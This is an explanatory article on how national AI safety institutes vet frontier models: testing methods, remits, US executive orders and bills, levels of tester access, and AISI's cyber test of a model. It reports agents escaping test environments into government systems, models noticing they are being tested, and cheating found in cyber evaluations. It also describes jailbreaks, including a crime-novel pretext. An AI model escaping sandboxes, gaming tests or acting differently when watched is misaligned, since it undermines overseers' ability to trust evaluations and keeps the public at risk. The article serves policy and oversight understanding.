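# Safety vetting of AI systems by a national AI safety institute, and ethical standards for private developers

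## What national AI safety institutes are and what vetting means

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have followed, including France and Japan. The institutes' names vary and keep changing. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American body has had three names in three years.

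Most of the institutes' work concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one in 2026. Vetting a model means testing it and using the result to inform or control its release. A university group that only measures how well a chatbot solves chemistry problems and publishes the scores has not vetted the chatbot. If an institute shows a developer a weakness a week before launch and the developer fixes it, the institute has vetted the model, even though nobody ordered the fix.

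### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. Testers might give it the tools a human hacker would use and see whether it can break into a practice website with a hidden flaw. A safeguard test measures how well protections stop people from misusing a model. A tester might ask a chatbot how to make a poison and, when it refuses, ask again under the pretext of writing a crime novel. A conduct test looks at what a model does without being asked. A tester might tell an AI assistant to book a dentist's appointment and check whether it also cancels a conflicting meeting.

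AISI publishes test results on both capabilities and safeguards. In December 2025, according to Computer Weekly, the institute found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from less than a tenth two years earlier. Its testers got past the safeguards on every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats all of a model's safety rules, had grown from minutes to several hours over a few model generations. Models have changed considerably since then, so these figures are now useful mainly as illustrations.

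One test can measure both capability and safeguards. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US centre, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. On capability, the models were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. On safeguards, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Some of those answers were probably fine, because the questions are deliberately ambiguous. But the researchers had expected models to refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low, and they found no such pattern.

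Conduct testing has become more urgent with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only replying in text. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists recent incidents in which agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. A capability test can show that a model is able to do this, while a conduct test examines whether it will do so unasked, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

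### How the institutes began and why their names changed

The British institute grew out of a government taskforce that was already hiring researchers in the summer of 2023. Ministers launched it around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park that November. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute was meant to keep the country from being "caught off guard" by progress in AI, and would cover both safety and security, in open-source and closed systems. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before release.

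The US government announced its own institute at the same summit, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. The AI Security Institute's timeline lists joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

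Both institutes then lost the word "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, the UK's science secretary at the time, announced the British change in Munich on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that "security" better described a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and was told to test models wherever they came from. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle assigned to other parts of the department. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance.

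It is debatable how much this changed in practice. Jennings-Trace, in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, quotes the official line that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's first technical post, in May 2024, partly supports this, since it covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities along with safeguards, all of which fit the new remit. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* was more pessimistic and interpreted the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. Kyle's letter does give that partnership prominence, but it ends by raising the possibility that models themselves could become dangerous without a malicious user, which is a long-standing AI safety concern.

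The American change went further. President Trump had rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". CAISI here refers to the centre at any date after June 2025.

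According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current remit is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. The remit does not mention bias or fairness, or assign them to another office. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This fits oddly with its other duties, because it means arguing abroad on behalf of the companies whose models it examines for danger.

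### Staff, money and legal standing in late 2026

The British institute is much larger. The AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, and it has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. Its directors in November 2026 were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it a further £120 million for testing and technical standards.

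CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that calls the centre "tiny". That pays for a few dozen specialists at most. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* gives a slightly higher figure, $11.0 million, and includes a request for $28.0 million in the 2027 financial year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

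The centre's leadership has been unsteady too. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. The same story reported that the centre no longer publishes its research, but NIST has issued guidance under the centre's newest name, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, with comments open until February 2027. In August, Congress began asking about the missing reports on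 particular AI systems, which outsiders would most want to read.

No law gives either body power over developers. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, at first with Anthropic and OpenAI and in 2026 also with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. The UK government once promised to put it on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026, however, the Commons committee found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps.

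### Four jobs that people confuse

An institute has usually neither "approved" a model nor "regulated" a company, though news stories often say it has. Testing produces findings. Setting standards means writing down what a model or developer ought to meet. Licensing means that nobody may release a model without permission, and punishing means fining developers, ordering them to withdraw a model or prosecuting them after a breach.

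The US road safety agency combines several of these jobs. It crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets binding national standards, as ABC News notes in its comparison with AI. It can also force recalls, but it does not license new car models, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. AI institutes mostly test systems and also set voluntary standards.

The table shows who was responsible for what in late 2026. For the institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Canada, it is based on the remits their governments gave them in 2024 and early 2025.

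| Body | Testing | Setting standards | Licensing | Punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes, by agreement | Methods and technical advice | No | No |
| US CAISI | Yes, by agreement | Guidelines and voluntary standards | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, by legal right | Oversees a code of practice | No, but it can seek a model's withdrawal | Yes, through fines |
| Japan | Yes, mainly methods and guides | Voluntary guidance | No | No |
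| South Korea | Yes, with research | Supports the ministry that makes the rules | No | No, the ministry does |
| Singapore | Yes, with research | Contributes to voluntary frameworks | No | No |
| India | Through partner institutions | Voluntary guidance | No | No |
| Canada | Mainly research | Contributes to guidance | No | No |

The EU AI Office is the exception because it is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and has powers under the EU AI Act. No body in the table issues licences. Among the large AI powers, China comes closest to licensing because public-facing AI services must clear a registration system before launch.

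The institutes also work together through an international network. Governments agreed to form it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. It has since dropped "safety" from its title as well, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network publishes shared testing practices and runs joint exercises, including one in July 2025 on how to test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. It cannot block a model's release in any country, but it lets institutes in different countries compare results, often on the same American or Chinese model.

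### Vetting and ethical standards

Vetting examines a model, while an ethical standard is a rule of responsible conduct for the company that makes it. Such standards range from broad principles, such as fairness, to detailed requirements that an auditor can certify. Testing a finished model cannot establish whether its developer had a right to the personal data it used for training, what it paid the people who labelled that data, or whether it told the public the truth about its last security incident. Checking these requires examining contracts, records and statements, and talking to staff. Mandatory incident reporting, liability and protection for whistleblowers, which are among the Commons committee's ten gaps, also concern the company's conduct.

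Safety vetting and ethical standards overlap. A standard can require a developer to submit its models for testing, and testers can measure some ethical problems, such as bias, fairly directly by giving a model the same job application under different names and comparing the replies. The British government's removal of bias from its institute's remit was therefore a decision about priorities. In *AI Security Institute*, Lloyd (2025) told the House of Lords that the official position is for existing regulators to handle most AI at the point of use, under data protection, competition and equality law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* sees merit in this approach but warns that many of those regulators lack the money, powers and technical skill for the job, which leaves bias and privacy poorly covered. Moving bias out of the safety institute is harmless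 only if the regulators who take it on are able to deal with it.

### By invitation, by right, or not at all

The central dispute is over whether governments should test private companies' models by invitation, by legal right, or not at all. Britain and the United States test by invitation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, the current American policy, as stopping short of licensing, and warns that a major developer can decline to join any voluntary scheme. Defenders of voluntary testing can point to AISI's record, which it built on goodwill, and argue that companies may be more candid with a partner than with an inspector. The Commons committee wants a legal right to test, on the grounds that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute and the company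 disagree about a model's safety. Opponents of any government role worry about delay, political interference in the findings, and the danger that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers, which the Congressional Research Service also raises. The argument for a legal right grew stronger in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days, but the episode showed that a third party could interrupt voluntary testing. A British statute would not fully solve that problem, since most of the developers are in the United States and China.

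## Choosing which models to test and getting access to them

Whether a government tests models by invitation or by legal right, someone has to decide which ones to test, because developers release thousands of models a year and an institute can examine only a handful closely. Lawmakers and officials have used three criteria: the amount of computing that went into a model, what the model can do, and the size of the company that made it.

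### Compute, capability or company size

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Several American texts set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, including President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, and California's 2025 frontier AI law.

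As a rule of thumb, the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European line and below the American one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of the same year used 37 billion parameters for any given token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well under both lines, although V3 competed with the best American models of its day.

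A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can work out whether a model meets it before training has finished, without any testing. But compute is only a proxy for ability. Engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, and many recent models also improve their answers by reasoning at length after training, using compute that the total leaves out. A developer who wants to avoid the threshold can stop just short of it, or train a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives the small model much of the ability with a fraction of the compute. California's law counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so developers can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. The European Commission can go further and designate a model that falls below the threshold if it judges the model as capable as those above it.

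Senator Mark Warner of Virginia used capability instead to decide which models to cover in a bill of July 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A definition like this would catch a cheap but dangerous model such as a future V3. But it is circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. The developer will usually run the first tests, and a developer that does not look hard for hacking ability is unlikely to find much. Read literally, "could be modified" might also cover a fairly harmless model that users could retrain to do harm.

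Company size is the easiest of the three to check, since it can be read from a firm's accounts, and using it spares small firms the paperwork. But it reveals little about any particular model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how an early draft of a House bill used revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales could have trained frontier models without having any duties under the bill. The post calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose start-up raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The bill's successor, the FRONTIER Act, applies its basic duties to anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of compute, and uses company size only to decide who has additional duties. A company could still try to avoid a size test by moving its research into a separate firm, unless the law counts affiliates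 together.

American officials have added a fourth distinction, between closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and open ones, which anyone can download. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that the administration's review process would cover only closed models, and GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* has a similar account from people familiar with the discussions. Exempting open models removes early testing where it would be most useful, because nobody can recall an open model after a bad result, whereas a developer can withdraw or patch a closed one. The practical argument for the exemption is that a government can download an open model and test it without asking anybody.

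No single threshold is enough. The most workable arrangement is probably to use compute as a simple first filter, then run a short capability test on models above the compute threshold, with a power to call in exceptions like V3. Executive Order 14409 uses a secret capability test without first filtering by compute.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST, so the American testing institute does not lead the government's main scheme for testing frontier models.

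One is a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack. A model that reaches a threshold score becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

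The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners are meant to be organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that would use early access to strengthen their defences. The framework must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against leaks by insiders.

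The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public release, although some summaries count it from release in general. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would comply with the order. So would one that offered none, because the section ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

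One reason to keep the NSA's hacking tests secret is that developers could otherwise train models on them, or train models to score just below the threshold. But Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that nobody outside government can comment on the criteria, though the public usually can when federal agencies set standards. The firm also expects the voluntary terms to become harder to refuse. Once most large developers take part, a company that stays out may face informal pressure and look careless if something goes wrong.

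Events in June suggested that the government was prepared to go beyond informal pressure. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, reports that the Commerce Department used an export-control power on 12 June to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two new models, and lifted the restriction on 30 June. Also in June, before the voluntary framework existed, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". A developer deciding whether to volunteer for the order's tests therefore knows that the government can use other laws against those that decline.

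Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration in August what standards it was applying and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. The framework was still unpublished on 6 October, two months after the order's deadline, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

### The case for an outside check on the NSA

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Mingyan Liu accepts the order's aims but criticises how it divides up the work. Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside party with the technical knowledge to catch mistakes sees the decision. A badly designed hacking test might pass a dangerous model or delay a harmless one, and nobody outside a few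 agencies would find out. Liu also objects that the order gives no criteria for trusted partners. A bank or water company that wants early access cannot tell what would qualify it, and has no standard to appeal to if officials turn it down.

The lack of criteria became more important once the government began choosing who gets early access to models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes now need government approval. The White House says participation is voluntary, but CNBC's two sources dispute this.

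Liu proposes a remedy for each problem. The Defense Department would name some federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors of the evaluation standards. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts and are usually run by universities or non-profit companies. Liu suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would make the final decision. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

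Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. This argument addresses the expense better than the delay. If an assessor checks each designation, even one week's work would take up nearly a quarter of a 30-day window. Having the assessor review only the benchmark itself, once or twice a year, would cause little delay and seems the better option.

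These centres may also not be fully independent. They have no stake in the developers' success, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA itself sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Such a centre might well catch a technical error, but it is less likely to tell its main customer in public that the whole approach is wrong. The government could publish criteria for trusted partners without a comparable drawback, and without waiting for anyone to set up an assessor.

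### The agreements with CAISI

The order's scheme exists alongside older agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in August 2024. These gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include the other frontier developers.

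The institute, by then called CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said that the agreements provided for tests before release and research on AI security, and that the institute had renegotiated its older partnerships to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that a spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, according to Edwards' *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

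Five companies make most of the leading American closed models. The May announcement did not include Meta, which also develops large models, or any Chinese developer. CAISI does examine Chinese models, but it has to wait until they are public.

The two channels partly overlap. CAISI looks at more than hacking and has agreements with named companies, while the order's process is narrower but open to any developer that volunteers. An American company with a strong new model may therefore deal with both CAISI, in the Commerce Department, and the NSA, in the Defense Department. The order does not specify which should go first or whether they should share results.

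### How much access testers get

A tester's access to a model can range from typing questions into the same service customers use to having a complete copy of the model on a government computer. What a test can establish depends heavily on the level of access.

Suppose a tester using the public interface asks a new model to write software that breaks into a hospital's network, and the model refuses. The refusal does not show whether the model is able to write the software. This matters because a criminal who finds a way around the refusal could use any such ability. Under the May agreements, CAISI can study versions with reduced or removed safeguards to see what a model can do without them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). If the version without safeguards also fails to write the software, the tester has much better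 evidence that the model cannot do it.

Testers can learn more from a model's internal reasoning, the working text it produces before its answer. Developers often hide this text from customers or show them only a summary. It might show that the model found the right flaw in the hospital's system but failed because of a trivial typing error, in which case the next version will probably succeed. It might also show that the model recognised the exercise as a test, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring. However, the text is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer.

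The deepest level of access is to the model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training. A tester with the weights and the software to run them can retrain the model for a particular task, study what happens inside it, and run it on a network with no connection to the developer. The separate network matters when test questions contain real secrets about weapons or flaws in government systems, because the government will not want to send them to a company's servers.

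| Level of access | What a tester can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the model treats ordinary users, and how well its safeguards hold | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | What the model can do for someone who gets past its protections | Why it succeeded or failed |
| Internal reasoning | How close a failure came to success, and whether the model noticed the test | Whether the text reflects everything that shaped the answer |
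| Weights and running software | What retraining can add, and how the model works inside | Much less, though testers may still fail to draw out its full ability |

Developers have good reason to hesitate before handing over weights, because every additional copy is another target for theft, and whoever steals one has the whole product. A compromise is for the developer to install the model in a secure room, where government testers can work with the weights but cannot take them away. For most tests of hacking ability, access to a version without safeguards and to its internal reasoning is probably enough. Testers need the weights to assess what a determined group could turn the model into, which is what Warner's phrase "could be modified to exhibit" covers.

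### Two bills that would make access compulsory

Warner introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act on 21 July 2026. The bill would require a provider of a frontier model to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access at least 21 calendar days before introducing the model into interstate or foreign commerce. The provider would have to hand over the weights, the configuration files and the software needed to run them. It would also have to enter the model in a public register kept by NIST, but could contest this requirement.

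The bill separates two jobs that the executive order combines. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, with members from several agencies and outside experts, would decide which capabilities make a model risky enough to count, and the NSA would receive the models. This partly meets Liu's objection, but some of the outside experts would work for developers, so the board would need its conflict-of-interest rules to keep them from judging their own employers' products. The timetable could also force companies to register models before anyone had settled which models to register. NIST would have 90 days to set up the board and open the register, but the board would not have to meet until day 120.

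Access would not give the government a veto over releases. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that a provider could release a model before testing is finished and without fixing the problems testers found. The NSA would only share guidance. The law firm also notes that the bill contains no procedure for disputes over test results and no rule for cases where 21 days is too short.

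The penalty for failing to give access is at least $100,000 for each day that the model stays on the market without the NSA's guidance. A company that missed the deadline and then cooperated would apparently keep accruing fines until the NSA issued that guidance. A company could avoid the penalty by withdrawing the model and providing access within the seven days that the attorney general would have to allow before bringing a case. The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million over a full year, which is little to a company that takes in billions, although the bill sets no maximum. A large developer would probably worry more about being ordered to withdraw a popular product. The duty to give access also depends on commerce, so it would seem not to apply to a model that a company used only for its own research.

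The bill has made little progress. At the end of August, PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, listed it as introduced, with no cosponsors or recorded votes. King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in its existing form before the session ended.

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, goes further. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and adopt safety plans. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

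On 29 September 2026 Warner asked the Senate to pass this bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, saying the bill would give the board and the department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the growing number of differing state laws, and warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, replied to the general case for self-regulation by asking whether companies about to sell shares to the public would put safety ahead of their valuations.

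Cruz's complaint about concentrated authority resembles Liu's about the NSA, though they would solve the problem differently. Cruz's complaint is stronger against the second bill than the first, because the second bill's board could enforce its own standards on companies, while the NSA under the first bill could only inspect and advise.

At least one Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, supports compulsory testing. He called for it in an article published on the day of Cruz's objection, and his earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. But Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by late September. Cruz said he was still working with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a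 Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, on a bill about catastrophic risks.

Cruz's objection blocked the shortcut but did not defeat the bill. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing it, but expected Congress to be away until after the elections of 3 November. Both of Warner's bills will lapse if they are not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and he would then have to reintroduce them.

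### Washington's request to go first

The White House interrupted AISI's voluntary access to new models while senators were arguing about compulsory access for American agencies. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI would normally have expected to test such models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director requested that the models go to American agencies first.

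A senior US official told Politico that the request was justified because the developers are American, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The executive order does not mention foreign institutes, but it is consistent with the request because it gives the government access to a covered model before "other trusted partners". If Washington regards AISI as one of those partners, the order places AISI's access after the US government's.

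After 22 September, AISI staff could presumably still test the public versions of the models, like anyone else. But because of the request, they lost the chance to find problems while the developer could still fix them before launch, along with any deeper access they would have had beforehand. Washington also lost the benefit of a second team, whose different methods might have noticed problems the first team missed.

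AISI's early access has since resumed, and it still depends on the developers' agreement. The official described a general policy, so the same thing could happen with the next important model. The companies could resist such a request more easily if they could cite a contract or a British law, but they also have to deal with a government that stopped the distribution of Anthropic's models in June. An agreement between London and Washington to test at the same time, as the two institutes did in 2024, would protect AISI better than a promise from the companies.

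### One model on three calendars

An imaginary American developer plans to release a closed model to the public on Tuesday 20 April 2027. It wants to give selected banks and power companies the model two weeks earlier, on 6 April, so they can look for weaknesses in their own systems. In this example, the model counts as a frontier model under both bills, and the NSA has designated it as covered under the order.

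| Rule | Access begins | Access counts back from | Working days for testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act, at least 21 days | 30 March at the latest | Introduction into commerce, taken here as 20 April | 15 |
| Executive Order 14409, up to 30 days | 7 March at the earliest | Release to trusted partners, 6 April | 21 at most |
| AI Safety Board bill, at least 45 days | 6 March at the latest | Release, taken here as 20 April | 31 |

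The 30-day and 45-day windows open only a day apart, because the order counts back from the earlier of the two releases. But the order's date is the earliest in a voluntary scheme, while the bill's would be a legal deadline. The 21-day window might also open sooner than it appears to, because the Secure A.I. Development Act does not define introduction into commerce. If the banks paid for their early copies, a court might decide that introduction took place on 6 April, which would make 16 March the deadline for giving the NSA access.

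Starting on 6 March would give testers more time, but the developer would probably still be adjusting the model, so testers would need to repeat some of their work on the final version. By 30 March the model would be closer to the product that people will use, but if testers found a serious problem after two weeks, the developer would have one week left to fix it.

AISI has the least time to test. If American agencies take the order's full 30 days and the US government insists on going first, British testers begin on 6 April and have ten working days before the public launch. If they find a way to make the model attack a power station on the ninth day of testing, they could warn the developer, as could the NSA, but neither the order nor the 21-day bill would require the company to postpone the release. Under the 45-day bill, that would depend on the standards the new board had set.

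## Testing for dangerous capabilities

Ten working days is long enough for some capability tests but not others. In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* divided the institute's testing into three tiers. Automated tests come first and take a week or two, including checks and a report. If they suggest a worrying gain in ability, staff spend another week or two testing the model by hand. If there is a large jump in ability or an alarming result, specialists then work on the model for several weeks and sometimes study how much it helps ordinary people. AISI called this an ideal it was working towards. The first tier is the weak point, because if the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, they will not trigger the slower tests that might have found it.

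### One test from start to finish

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. A test like this starts from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and how. Here the threat is someone who already has access to part of a company's network, perhaps through a stolen password, and wants to use an AI model to take over the rest without a skilled hacker's help.

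AISI could not test the model's attacks on a real company, so it built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The simulation is easier to attack than many real networks because nobody is watching for intruders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

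Testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A model that can only reply to messages cannot attack a network, so testers give it a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. They also adjust its instructions and settings, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which two weeks spent improving one model's scaffold raised its success rate on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. AISI keeps the tasks it uses for this tuning separate from the tasks it uses for scoring, because a model tuned on the test itself would seem more capable than it is.

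Test results also depend on the computing budget. Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt and was still making progress when it reached that limit, so AISI expects that it would have done better with a larger budget.

A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers repeat each task. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, so a single attempt would probably have failed.

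Hacking tests are fairly simple to score, because testers can hide short pieces of text, called flags, that a model should find only by breaking in. A program then checks whether the model has the right text. But in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone also needs to look at how the model got its answer. For written answers, experts write a marking guide, and another AI model usually does the marking after testers have compared its marks with those of human experts.

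A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, and the task was estimated to take a human 20 hours. For other tests, the right comparison is a person with a search engine, because releasing a model adds little danger if a criminal could get the same information from an ordinary web search.

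Testing ends with a written finding. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems on its own once it had access to the network, but that it could not tell from the test whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI published this finding. Until December 2025 it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2024 AISI thought the science of testing was not developed enough for it to certify a model as safe based on its findings.

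### Hacking

Single challenges are the oldest hacking tests and the cheapest to run. Each gives the model a target with a particular weakness, such as badly implemented encryption, and asks it to find the flag. AISI sorts its challenges by the experience a human would need, from technical non-experts to specialists with more than ten years in the field. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the suite had 95 tasks at four difficulty levels by the time AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

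A model that can solve individual challenges may still fail to combine those skills into an attack, so AISI built simulated networks to test this. Mythos Preview failed one of them, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

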